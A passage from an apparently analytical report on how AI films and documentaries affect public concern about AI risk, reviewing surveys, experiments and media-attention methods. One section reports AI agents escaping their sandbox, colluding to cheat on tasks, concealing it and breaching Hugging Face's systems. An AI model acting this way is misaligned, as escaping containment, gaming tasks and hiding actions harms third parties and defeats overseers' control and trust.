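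The Center's requests to viewers are narrower than the question Roher asks. The Center for Humane Technology's campaign page, *The AI Doc*, offers a discussion guide, a policy report called *The AI Roadmap* and an invitation to join a group called the Human Movement. The report and the movement share seven principles, none of which mentions extinction. Under these principles, for example, companies should test products before billions of people use them, accept the same liability as carmakers and not design AI to seem human. The gains in productivity should not go only to the firms that make AI. The principles also call for international limits, because countries could use AI to spy on and destabilise one another.

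This may be sensible campaigning, if Trippenbach and colleagues are right that messages about extinction do not mobilise people for long. The campaign's allies also have different priorities. They include Fairplay, which works to protect children from marketing, and the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. These groups would find it easier to agree on product testing than on the odds of human survival. But because no one could sue after human extinction, a viewer persuaded by Yudkowsky might reasonably wonder how liability like a carmaker's would help.

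It is unknown whether any of this worked. Nobody appears to have surveyed viewers before and after they watched *The AI Doc*, or counted the screenings that supporters held. It is also hard to find any record of a screening for members of Congress, or of a member citing the film during the September alarm. The film's clearest documented effect is on coverage. Democracy Now! interviewed Roher and Harris on 8 October, more than six months after the cinema release, and explained that hacks and other AI incidents had alarmed researchers in the meantime. Roher said that he was "really scared" and was struggling to keep what he had learned separate from the rest of his life. Harris argued that the race between companies and countries would change once "the fear of all of us losing" outweighed each competitor's fear of losing to the others.

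### *AI Gone Wild* and the breach at Hugging Face

Four days after that interview, Netflix released *AI Gone Wild*, a 27-minute film that was timed to the news. It reconstructs the July break-in at Hugging Face, an event some people nicknamed Skynet Day, and belongs to Instadocs, a series of quickly made documentaries. *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026), an article on Netflix's promotional site, says the series is meant to arrive "at the height of the conversation". *AI Gone Wild* came out about three months after the break-in, whereas Roher's film took about three years.

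The intruders were AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI's researchers had given them tasks and cut them off from the internet and from one another. According to Pozirekides, hundreds of them got out, worked together to cheat on the tasks, and went to great lengths to hide what they had done. Over two days they took about 17,000 actions on Hugging Face's systems. Some of these might have been serious crimes if people had committed them.

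The breach is closer to the loss of control that researchers worry about than almost anything in the fiction described so far. Like Musk's imaginary spam filter, the agents were trying to get better results on their tasks, and they broke into another company's servers to do so. But the attack was small and lasted only two days, so it falls well short of the loss of control described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

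Netflix advertises the film with the question "Did AI just commit a felony?" The question is catchy but misleading, because criminal law applies to people and companies, not programs. The publicity also raises the better question of who would be responsible if a future swarm of agents hurt somebody and nobody could explain why.

The interviewees include Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had investigated the attack and works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The journalists Kevin Roose and Nitasha Tiku also appear, as does Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027* and is also in *The AI Doc*. None of the five works for OpenAI. With so short a production schedule, the film had to rely on people who were ready to talk, mainly the victim, an investigator and commentators.

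*AI Gone Wild* appeared after the break-in became news in July and after the September alarm in Congress had come and gone, so it could not have started the worry about rogue agents. At most, it kept the story going and explained it to people who had not followed the technical reports. No viewing figures seem to be available to show how many people it reached.

### Amazon drops *Artificial*

*Artificial* drew news coverage well before anyone could see it. Luca Guadagnino's film stars Andrew Garfield as Sam Altman and covers the events around his dismissal in November 2023, when OpenAI's board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The cast also includes Monica Barbaro, Yura Borisov, Mark Rylance, and Ike Barinholtz as Elon Musk.

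Amazon MGM Studios was going to release *Artificial*. In late February 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI and signed a multiyear partnership with the company. Knapp (2026) reported in *Amazon MGM Drops Luca Guadagnino’s Nearly Completed Sam Altman Movie* that the studio dropped the film in June, when it had cost $40 million and was almost finished. Amazon said the film would "be better served" by another studio.

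An obvious suspicion is that Amazon dropped *Artificial* because it did not want to sell an unflattering film about the head of OpenAI, a company in which it had just invested. The timing supports this much better than it supports the theories about *The AI Doc*. Amazon decided to drop the film within four months of investing, and a studio seldom gives up a film with famous actors when it has already paid for nearly all of it. However, Amazon never confirmed that reason, and it may also have doubted the film's commercial prospects. It did not avoid every film that raises doubts about OpenAI, since its streaming service offered *The AI Doc* in September. But offering another studio's film, in which Altman speaks for himself, is less awkward than releasing a satire about a business partner under Amazon's own name.

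Neon, an independent distributor whose films *Parasite* and *Anora* won Oscars, bought the worldwide rights to *Artificial* after several companies bid. Coyle (2026) reported the sale for the Associated Press on 30 June in *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon*. Neon would not say what it paid, but promised a 2026 release and an Academy Awards campaign.

If Amazon hoped to spare OpenAI embarrassment, the decision probably made things worse. It gave reporters a story about *Artificial* in June, when there was no premiere to write about, and another when Neon stepped in. These stories were about money and influence and had little to do with whether AI is dangerous. But they did raise the question of who will be free to criticise AI companies when so many other businesses have a stake in them, which matters for AI risk.

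### The New York premiere

*Artificial* premiered at the New York Film Festival on Monday 5 October, four weeks after Coxon's post. Reviewers who found it funny also tended to find it frightening. In *NYFF 2026*, written for Roger Ebert's website, Cheshire (2026) gave his first reaction as "Brilliant. And scary." The Italian channel Sky TG24's *Artificial di Luca Guadagnino conquista la critica al debutto a NY* (2026) described early reactions to a hard-hitting black comedy and cited Variety's opinion that it might be Guadagnino's best work in ten years. The mxdwn Movies headline was *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Praised For Its Nuanced, Unflattering Portrayal Of Sam Altman* (2026). ScreenAnarchy dissented, joking in the headline of its *New York 2026 Review* (2026) that the film "Doesn't Make a Bigger Splash", a reference to Guadagnino's earlier film *A Bigger Splash*.

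At least two reviewers connected the story with existential risk, though its plot is a quarrel over who should run a company. The headline of Magidson (2026), in *NYFF Film Review*, described it as a look at "the Irresponsibility That Could Lead to Our AI Doom". Ryan (2026), in *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, expected most people to compare it with *The Social Network*, the 2010 film about Facebook's founder, also with Garfield. It reminded him more of *The Wolf of Wall Street*, Martin Scorsese's 2013 film about a crooked stockbroker, except that this time "the dirtbag party boy is in charge of the future of humanity".

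This villain differs from those in most films about AI. Unlike Skynet or the Entity, an irresponsible executive is easy to believe in, and laws can restrain him. But he makes the problem look simpler than it is. Many researchers think that even a careful and honest company might lose control of a very powerful system, because nobody yet has a reliable way to give it the right goals. A viewer of *Artificial* could miss this and conclude that OpenAI just needs a better boss.

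Ryan still has mixed feelings about *The Wolf of Wall Street*, his point of comparison, because people argued when it came out about whether it exposed its crooks or made them look glamorous. A film star's performance could make Altman look glamorous too. Guadagnino can be harsher than Roher because a drama does not need its subject to agree to an interview, but viewers cannot easily tell which conversations in his film took place and which the writers made up.

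So far the film's influence has been limited to festival audiences and people who read about it. ScreenAnarchy gave its cinema release date as December, too late to play any part in the alarm of September. The New York festival was a promising place to start, though. Cheshire notes that *Marty Supreme* premiered there a year earlier and went on to take nearly $200 million worldwide.

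## Does fiction raise concern about AI or make it seem less serious?

Reviewers at the New York festival found *Artificial* scary, but a few critics' reactions are weak evidence of how fiction affects everyone else. Researchers studying larger groups have found little sign that it changes what most people think about AI. However, they have mostly measured whether people support AI or like robots, rather than whether they fear existential risk. There seem to be few, if any, experiments that randomly assigned people to watch a frightening film about AI and then asked them how dangerous they thought AI was.

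### What science fiction fans think of AI

The simplest approach is to ask people whether films influenced them. *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (2026) did this with 151 computer science and humanities students at the Central University of Jammu, in India, and 67.5 percent said science fiction films were a primary influence on their views of AI. But people are poor judges of where their opinions come from. A student who remembers *The Terminator* vividly may credit it with an opinion that came from a lecturer or from using ChatGPT. The percentage also doesn't show whether the films made students more worried or more hopeful.

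Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, surveyed 287 people. Of these, 132 took part in London at an event where audiences dress up and explore sets before a surprise film, which that month was *Blade Runner*. The others answered online. Respondents marked which of 12 robot films they had seen and separately completed an 11-item questionnaire about negative attitudes towards robots, so they did not have to guess whether the two were connected.

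Riek and colleagues found that people who had seen more of the films on their list had a better opinion of robots. The correlation between films seen and negative attitudes was −0.281, so the number of films accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in attitudes. The list included *The Terminator* and *2001* as well as gentler films. Only *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, which all have sympathetic robots, had a significant relationship with attitudes individually, and people who had seen them were more positive. None of the menacing films was significantly associated with more negative attitudes.

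A sample chosen to represent the whole country gave a result similar to that from the costumed *Blade Runner* audience. University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) describes online interviews with about 1,900 American adults in March 2020. Of those who frequently watched science fiction, 67 percent favoured doing more to develop AI, compared with 55 percent of those who did not watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found this fascinating because films so often make AI the villain.

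These results give some reason to doubt that frightening films simply make viewers afraid. But they do not show that films reassure people, because viewers choose what to watch.

### How a selection effect could produce these results

Riek and colleagues noted that people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology. That interest alone could produce the Delaware figures, as an invented example shows.

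Suppose a polling firm interviews 300 people who often watch science fiction and 300 who never do. In both groups, 80 percent of technology enthusiasts and 50 percent of everyone else favour developing AI, so the films have no effect on anyone's opinion. But enthusiasts like science fiction, so there are many more of them among the viewers.

| | Frequent viewers | Non-viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Technology enthusiasts | 170, of whom 136 favour AI | 50, of whom 40 favour AI |
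| Everyone else | 130, of whom 65 favour AI | 250, of whom 125 favour AI |
| Total | 300, of whom 201 favour AI (67%) | 300, of whom 165 favour AI (55%) |

The firm finds a gap of 12 percentage points even though watching science fiction changed nobody's mind. The same thing can happen with the film count in London. If robot enthusiasts have typically seen nine of the 12 films and other people three, those who have seen more films will like robots more, even if no film made anyone like robots.

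A selection effect can also hide real fear. Suppose that watching science fiction frightens people and lowers support for AI among frequent viewers by five points, from 67 to 62 percent. The firm would then find 62 percent in favour among viewers and 55 percent among non-viewers. It might correctly report that fans are fonder of AI than other people, but wrongly conclude that the films are harmless.

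### Comparing people who are otherwise alike

One remedy is to compare viewers and non-viewers who are otherwise similar. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, did this using the same Delaware survey. They combined answers to three questions, about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it altogether, into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). They then adjusted for education, income, age, politics, religion, trust in scientists, news habits and several other factors.

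Once they did this, watching science fiction had no significant relationship with support for AI. The estimated difference between people who seldom watched it and people who watched nearly every day was about an eighth of a point. The researchers re-interviewed 1,205 of the same people that autumn, and science fiction viewing in March did not predict whether someone's support had risen or fallen since. This is roughly what we would expect if the 12-point gap mostly reflected who watches science fiction.

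Brewer and colleagues found a less simple pattern when they looked at combinations of habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans had an estimated score of 2.89 in the autumn, compared with 2.30 for people who did not watch it. Among people who did not follow such news, fans and non-viewers scored almost the same. But fans who regularly talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues scored 1.77, compared with 2.65 for fans who never did.

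Brewer and colleagues suggest that news about AI, which was mostly favourable in 2020, may have encouraged fans to see the menacing machines as far-fetched. Conversation may have had the opposite effect, because people would rather discuss a murderous computer than a helpful one. If so, a frightening film might most affect people who discuss it afterwards. However, the combinations of fiction with news or conversation explained less than one additional percent of the variation in support, and the survey did not ask what people had talked about.

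People can also support a technology while expecting harm from it. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025), in *Artists or art thieves*, surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI image generators. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art but also more likely to believe that the generators would take jobs. A survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 found that science fiction viewers were more supportive of technology for uploading human minds, although *Black Mirror* and *Pantheon* both show uploaded people forced to work as slaves. Fiction may make a technology more interesting even when the story is a warning.

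### Who believes that AI could take over

Support for AI is an indirect measure of concern about existential risk. In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) came closer to measuring that concern by asking 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 what AI can do. Just over half thought it could replace human jobs, and 19 percent thought it could take over the world.

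People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe in an AI takeover. They were more likely to think AI could replace jobs or spy on people, but so were those who got information from the news. The two groups overlapped, because most people had more than one source.

Whether people found AI on screen realistic mattered more. Among those who did, 24 percent thought AI could take over the world, compared with 19 percent of those who considered it unrealistic. Nader and colleagues treat this difference as significant, but the second group had only 175 people, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. Other differences were larger. People who found AI on screen realistic were less likely to think that AI could replace jobs (54 percent against 69) or carry out surveillance (45 against 59). They were also more optimistic about AI's future.

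This fits the complaint that films about killer machines distract people from algorithmic harm, since AI is already used for surveillance. But people's existing worries could easily affect how realistic they find the films. Someone who already thinks AI could conquer the world has more reason to call *The Terminator* realistic than someone who mainly worries about cameras and layoffs.

Many people in Britain had heard of the idea of an AI takeover and were concerned about it. For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed a representative sample of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom and presented those who had heard of AI with eight common ideas about it. One, labelled "Uprising", was that AI might make computers more powerful than people. Of those who answered, 44 percent had met the idea in the media or in conversation, 45 percent were concerned about it and only 7 percent were excited.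 Thirty percent thought it likely to come true, while 16 percent thought it unlikely. More people, 51 percent, were concerned that machines might replace humans in jobs and relationships.

It is unclear how much of this worry came from fiction, because the question about where people had come across the idea did not separate films from news or conversation. When 622 people described AI in their own words, only 14 mentioned fiction, and two named *The Terminator*. In the Delaware survey, 11 percent mentioned fiction when asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, and 35 of the 1,936 respondents named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Fiction is evidently not most people's first thought about AI, but it could still have supplied ideas whose origin they have forgotten. A quarter of the British descriptions involved robots, which is how films usually portray AI, but people may have been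 thinking of real robots.

### Experiments with labels, pictures and a whole film

Experiments can avoid the selection effect by randomly assigning what each participant sees. Large enough groups will contain about the same proportion of technology enthusiasts, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from what they saw.

For an experiment in their study of autonomous weapons, Carpenter and Young asked 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinions on the weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The researchers wrote in Good Authority that neither thinking about the films first nor the phrase "killer robots" significantly changed opinions in the sample as a whole.

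The result did depend on viewing habits. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons anyway, and their opposition was even stronger if the list of films came first. This increase is hard to explain as a selection effect because it depended on the order of the questions. But only those who had seen the most science fiction reacted this way, and few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words. The experiment tested the effect of reminding people of films they had already seen, and watching one for the first time might have a larger effect.

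Fans were more hostile to the technology in this study but seemed friendlier to the one in the Delaware survey. The two findings are compatible, because someone can welcome AI in medicine and still not want it to choose whom to kill. They are a reason not to assume that a person has the same attitude to every use of AI.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) used an experiment within the Delaware survey to test whether pictures affect opinions of AI. Before giving their opinions, participants saw either no picture, familiar voice assistants, two friendly robots, or film villains: the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron from *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. They were also randomly assigned to read a sentence about the benefits of AI, one about its dangers, both or neither. The sentence about dangers said AI "could spell the end of humanity", which is almost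 what Hawking told the BBC in 2014.

The pictures alone had no significant effect on support for AI. People who read neither sentence averaged 2.50 on the scale from 0 to 4. Those who read only about the dangers averaged 2.41, and those who read only about the benefits averaged 2.59, but neither group differed reliably from the first.

But the pictures did seem to matter in combination with the text. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who read about the dangers and saw Skynet and Ultron, and highest (2.70) among people who read about the benefits and saw the voice assistants. This gap of about half a point overstates the effect of the villains, because the two groups also read opposite sentences. Each of the 16 combinations of text and picture had only about 120 people.

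This experiment is one of the few that bear on the trivialization argument, because it paired a warning with a picture of villains, much as newspapers put Terminators beside warnings. Support for AI was lowest when the two appeared together. If the picture had made the warning look ridiculous, support should have been higher with the picture than without it. But Bingaman and colleagues asked whether people supported AI, not whether they believed the warning, and someone can dislike AI without thinking that it could end humanity.

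People may also borrow an image from fiction without adopting the view of AI it seems to suggest. In Brewer and colleagues' Delaware survey, people who mentioned fictional machines when asked about AI were not significantly more or less supportive of it than others.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed people an entire film, which is a better test of cinema's effect than a picture or a sentence. They recruited students, mostly women in their early twenties, and excluded anyone who had seen or heard of the two films used. They randomly assigned 29 of the remaining 56 to watch *Robot and Frank*, a 2012 film in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2012 science fiction film without robots. The two groups found their films equally absorbing.

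Afterwards, students who had seen *Robot and Frank* scored a full point higher on a five-point scale for how clear an idea they had of what a care robot could do for an elderly person. But they were not significantly more willing to use one. The average difference in willingness was 0.16 points, and with so few students, the true effect could have been anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds.

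Appel and colleagues asked the same questions again about 16 days later. The clearer idea of the robot had lasted, and willingness to use one was still much the same in both groups. A single film can therefore teach people something they remember for at least two weeks without changing how willing they are to use a robot.

Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robot found it easier to imagine one fitting into their lives, and those who could imagine this were more willing to use one. The film may have influenced some students this way. But the study randomized only which film each student saw, so those who came away with a clearer idea of the robot may already have been more open to robots.

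The film also portrayed technology in a friendly way. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a story in which technology is the dangerous result of human arrogance might have led to more negative attitudes. *Ex Machina* and *The Terminator* tell that kind of story, so this experiment doesn't show what effect they have.

### What *The Day After Tomorrow* did to its audience

When *The Day After Tomorrow* came out in 2004, several teams of climate researchers questioned people about the danger it portrays. AI researchers have not done the same for films about AI, but the climate studies give some idea of how large an effect a successful disaster film can have.

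Lowe and colleagues compared the views of British filmgoers before and after they saw the film. Afterwards, the filmgoers were more concerned about climate change but thought it less likely to cause extreme events. They were also more concerned about other environmental risks, including radioactive waste, which the film is not about. Many felt strongly motivated to act but did not know what they could do.

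*The Day After Tomorrow* thus seems to have made the same people more worried about the climate and less likely to believe the film's own scenario, in which New York freezes within days. A film about AI might likewise make viewers uneasy about the technology while convincing them that machine uprisings happen only in films. Researchers would need to measure both concern and perceived likelihood to detect both effects.

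In the United States, *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* found that 83 percent of people who had seen the film were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of those who had not. As with the surveys of *Don't Look Up* viewers, some of this gap may be a selection effect.

Even if the film caused the entire gap, it could hardly have changed national opinion. About one American adult in ten saw it in a cinema, so an 11-point rise in concern among them would raise the national figure by about one point, which an ordinary opinion poll could not reliably detect. *Transcendence* sold fewer than three million tickets in North America, so the same effect on its viewers would have raised the national figure by little more than a tenth of a point.

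The evidence on how long the concern lasted is weaker. Lowe and colleagues describe a short-term change, and the American survey took place within weeks of the release. Concern that people report just after seeing a film may fade before the next election.

### What fiction probably changes

Fiction probably does more to attract attention to AI than to change opinions about it. The media storm over *The Day After Tomorrow* began before anyone could have seen the film, so its effect on news coverage did not depend on persuading an audience. Similarly, an earlier survey by Carpenter found that calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" did not increase public support for a campaign to ban them, but she thought the phrase did affect how the media covered the campaign. In her view, the campaigners were drawing on a fear that people already had. But none of these studies of AI fiction measured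 whether a film's release led to more searches or news stories, so the evidence about attention has to come mainly from what happened around each release.

The evidence suggests that fiction has little or no effect on most people's fear of AI, though perhaps a larger one on that of devoted fans. This is not settled, because most of the studies predate ChatGPT. When Bingaman and colleagues ran their experiment, 13 percent of the Americans surveyed had heard nothing about AI. A film might have less influence now that so many people have used AI and can judge it for themselves, or more because its plot seems closer to real life.

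Experiments are also badly suited to testing cultivation, the slow influence of many stories over many years. Researchers can show a film to one group and not another, but they cannot find many adults in rich countries who have never seen a dangerous machine on screen. If decades of such stories have made everybody slightly more afraid of AI, viewers and non-viewers in a survey may differ only a little, even though the total influence was large.

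Fewer studies have examined fiction's effect on support for regulation than its effect on fear. The Delaware researchers asked about banning AI altogether, and Carpenter and Young asked about autonomous weapons. It is hard to find a study of whether fiction makes people favour measures governments have debated, such as compulsory safety tests or a pause in training the largest models.

Other kinds of fiction can change political attitudes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) found in three experiments that popular dystopian stories increased support for radical and violent political action, according to the summary in Poliscidata's *Dystopian Fiction Fans Might Actually Welcome Violence*. But regulation requires people to trust a government with more power, and the government is often the villain in a dystopia. Films about AI seldom have a heroic regulator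 either. In *The Terminator* and *Mission: Impossible*, a few brave people have to destroy the machine themselves.

*The As-If Machine* (October 2026), a more recent experiment, tested what-if scenarios instead of films. An AI system personalised the scenarios for each participant to make distant policy risks feel close. They did make the risks feel closer, but their effect on policy attitudes was less dependable. Compared with an ordinary written scenario, they raised support for science funding by 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to just above 56 percent of it. They raised support for protecting satellites from cyberattack by 0.54 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person above about 70 percent of the group.

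One possible explanation is that people had firmer opinions about science funding. Political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in attitudes to science funding as in attitudes to satellites. If opinions on AI regulation are as unsettled as those on satellites, a vivid story might change them quite a lot. This is a guess, because the experiments did not cover AI risk and used personalised scenarios, which put the reader in the story in a way that a film cannot.

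Feeling powerless may also keep people who fear AI from supporting action. In the British survey, 62 percent disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. One person asked, "Who is going to ask me?" A film in which only a genius or a soldier can stop the machine is unlikely to make viewers feel less powerless, but nobody appears to have tested whether such films make them feel more so.

Researchers have hardly tested whether fiction makes people readier to dismiss the risk of AI, so there are only hints. Nader and colleagues found that 49 percent of people who rated the *Terminator* films considered their portrayal of AI unrealistic, while 35 percent considered it realistic. More raters found *Black Mirror* (57 percent) and *Her* (54 percent) realistic. People who find the most famous story about a machine uprising unrealistic may still take the underlying danger seriously.

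Before their survey, Nader and colleagues showed clips from *Terminator 2* and other films to small groups of university students and staff in Texas. Only one participant called doomsday scenarios like the one in *The Terminator* realistic, but added that a real disaster would look nothing like the film. The participant expected a system that was brilliant in one way and extremely stupid in another, which would "accidentally turn the world into ash" while trying to improve some product. This is similar to Bostrom's paperclip example and much closer than Skynet to what researchers worry about.

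No one seems to have published a direct test of whether fiction trivializes AI risk, though one would not be difficult to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch *The Terminator* or a thriller without AI, then give everyone the same warning about AI from a scientist. They would ask how likely the danger was, how bad it would be and whether the scientist deserved to be taken seriously, and ask again a few months later. If the people who had watched *The Terminator* found the scientist less believable, the film would have trivialized the risk.

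## Comparing the cases: did the releases come before the peaks of attention?

The evidence on whether films raise attention to AI risk comes mostly from dates. Of the nine cases, only *Transcendence* opened just as a series of prominent warnings was starting. The others came out after the nearest peak of attention, months or years before it, or on a date that campaigners chose to match an event.

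### The nine cases side by side

Where a case includes several works, the table uses the one most clearly linked to public debate. Some peaks in attention were about surveillance, face recognition or a cloned voice, not existential risk.

| Work | Release | Audience | Nearest peak | Which came first | Who carried it into debate | Strongest documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transcendence* | 18 April 2014 | Fewer than 3 million North American tickets | Warnings by Hawking and Musk, April 2014 to January 2015 | Film and first warning on the same weekend | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark, Wilczek | A newspaper headline and a radio interview |
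| *Her* | December 2013 | $48.3 million worldwide | Dispute over ChatGPT's Sky voice, May 2024 | The film, by ten years | Sam Altman | Altman's one-word post fed the dispute |
| *The Terminator* | October 1984 | No comparable figure | Warnings of 2014; Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | The film, by decades | Journalists, Musk, General Selva | A shorthand that nearly everyone recognises |
| *Person of Interest* | 2011–2016 | About 16 million an episode in 2012–13 | Snowden disclosures, June 2013 | The series, by 21 months | Reporters and Jonathan Nolan | Articles and interviews in summer 2013 |
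| *Slaughterbots* | 12 November 2017 | More than 70 million views by the end of 2018 | United Nations talks that month | Timed to coincide | Russell and the Future of Life Institute | Stills replaced some Terminator pictures, by Russell's account |
| *Coded Bias* | January 2020; Netflix, April 2021 | No figure | Companies' retreat from face recognition, June 2020 | Festival premiere before, Netflix after | Buolamwini and Kantayya | Use by teachers and existing campaigns |
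| *Dead Reckoning* | 12 July 2023 | About $570 million worldwide | Spring 2023 | The peak | Bruce Reed | Reed's remark about Biden's worries |
| *Oppenheimer* | 21 July 2023 | $976.1 million worldwide | Spring 2023 | The peak | Christopher Nolan | Wider use of the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" |
| *The AI Doc* | March 2026; Netflix, 15 September | About 100,000 American tickets; at most 2.2 million Netflix views in six days | September 2026 | Cinemas before, Netflix after | Center for Humane Technology | Fresh interviews with its director |

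*Her*, *The Terminator* and *Person of Interest* came back into the news because of events long after their release. A before-and-after comparison around their release dates would miss this later attention.

The nine cases are also famous because somebody cited them when attention was high, so they cannot show how often a film about AI is released without anyone mentioning the danger. To find that out, a researcher would have to start from a full list of AI films, including the forgotten ones, and then look for peaks of attention.

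### How to test a film for acceleration

Nobody can observe how much attention AI risk would have received without a film, so researchers have to estimate it. They count searches or news stories about AI risk each week, use the counts from before the film's release to forecast those after it, and compare the forecast with the actual counts.

Suppose that in the six weeks before publicity begins for *The Quiet Grid*, the invented thriller about power stations, newspapers publish 100, 105, 110, 115, 120 and 125 stories about AI risk. These numbers are also invented. The count grows by five a week, so the forecast continues at that rate. For simplicity, the publicity starts on opening day in this example.

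| Week after release | Forecast | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 190 | +60 |
| 2 | 135 | 165 | +30 |
| 3 | 140 | 150 | +10 |
| 4 | 145 | 145 | 0 |
| Total | 550 | 650 | +100 |

The film seems to have added 100 stories, about 18 percent. Comparing the four weeks with the earlier weekly average of 112.5 would overestimate its effect at 200 stories, because attention was already rising.

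Forecasts are also wrong in ordinary weeks, so if this one is usually off by up to 15 stories, the extra ten in the third week could be chance. The researcher should also check stories about power cuts that don't mention AI. If those rose too, a real power cut may explain both increases. If coverage later fell 100 stories below the forecast, the film only brought forward stories that newspapers would have run anyway, which would still make it an accelerant, but a weaker one.

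Nobody appears to have published such a test for a film about AI, but researchers have done it for other films. *Barbie* ends with its heroine arriving to see a gynecologist. In *Online Search Interest in Gynecologists After the Release of the Film Barbie*, Senechal, Bray and colleagues (2024) used more than a year of weekly American search data to forecast how many searches there would have been without the film's release. In the week after the release, searches for gynecologists were 51.3 percent above the forecast, and searches about what a gynecologist is or does were 154.1 percent above it. Searches for gynecologist appointments did not change, nor did searches about doctors in general, which were included as a comparison.

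Veríssimo, Anderson and Tlusty (2019), in *Did the movie Finding Dory increase demand for blue tang fish?*, found a similar pattern. Searches for Dory's species were about twice the expected level in the week after the film opened, though the estimate was rough, and returned to normal within about two months. American imports of the fish and visits to aquariums probably did not rise. Searches had jumped even more sharply in late 2014, well over a year before the release. Veríssimo and colleagues link that jump to Pixar's first announcement of details about the film. A forecast of expected searches based on weeks when the publicity was already running could therefore hide much of a film's effect.

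Veríssimo and his co-authors also describe how a weak claim about a film can become accepted. After *Finding Nemo* in 2003, news outlets around the world reported a rush to buy clownfish. Academic papers cited the news reports, and later papers cited those papers. But the only peer-reviewed analysis of clownfish sales at the time did not support the story. Reed's remark about Biden and *Dead Reckoning* grew in a similar way, but faster, as outlets repeated it.

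### Why July 2023 defeats the test

*Oppenheimer* opened on the same day as *Barbie*. The test works for *Barbie* because Senechal and colleagues could say that no other major event was likely to change interest in gynecology. But six events related to AI risk fell within 16 days: the release of a Netflix documentary on killer robots, *Dead Reckoning*, an actors' strike partly about AI, *Oppenheimer*, the White House's agreement with seven AI companies, and Alex Karp's essay on AI weapons. The agreement came on *Oppenheimer*'s opening day, so weekly counts cannot separate their effects. A check on other subjects would not help, because all these events could have led to stories about the dangers of AI.

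The weeks before the films opened are also a poor baseline, because they followed that spring's open letters and warnings. On 8 June 2023, more than a month before either film opened, a blogger for the University of Nottingham searched a news database for AI and "existential risk" and found more than 2,000 articles.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that weekly stories fell from 400 at the start of June to 300 at the start of July. Without the films, the count in early August would have been 200 if the decline had continued at the same rate, or 300 if it had levelled off. If the actual count was 300, the films either raised coverage by half or had no effect, and the data are not enough to determine which.

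Counting stories that mention a film would show how often reporters used it, but not how many would have written about AI anyway. Japan offers a more promising comparison, because *Oppenheimer* did not open there until March 2024. Nobody seems to have checked whether Japanese coverage of AI risk rose then, which would help separate the film's effect from that of other events in July 2023. The comparison would be imperfect, because Japanese readers had already heard plenty about the film.

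### What the news, search and polling series record

*The New York Times* began writing more about AI years before *Transcendence* was released. Fast and Horvitz gathered more than three million of the newspaper's articles from 1986 to 2016 for *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and paid online workers to label the paragraphs about AI. The share of articles discussing AI rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz were unsure why, but suggested progress in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers as possible causes. Throughout the period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

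The share of AI articles mentioning a fear of losing control of AI also grew, to more than three times its 1980s level. Fast and Horvitz illustrated this fear with "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios", so even people measuring the fear had come to use films as shorthand for it. But the newspaper linked AI to science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, so the films of 2014 and 2015 don't seem to explain the trend on their own. The data can't rule out a smaller effect, because the counts are yearly and the workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years.

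In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) found that articles in *The Wall Street Journal* containing both an AI term and a word such as "danger" or "crisis" rose from 0.31 percent of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, most sharply after 2022. Some of these articles mention a danger unrelated to AI. Shen also found that the peaks in one strand of this coverage came mainly from policy news, such as the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' safety commitments. Shen was not looking for films, so this is only indirect evidence against films as a cause of the peaks.

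Search data could be more precise, but the published index is too coarse. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combines American Google searches for 20 AI-related terms into one monthly figure, so all of July 2023 is a single point. Some of the terms are technical, so the index tracks interest in AI more than worry about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) found little strong evidence that the prominent warnings since ChatGPT had raised public interest in regulating AI. If those warnings from scientists and company heads had so little effect, a thriller probably had less.

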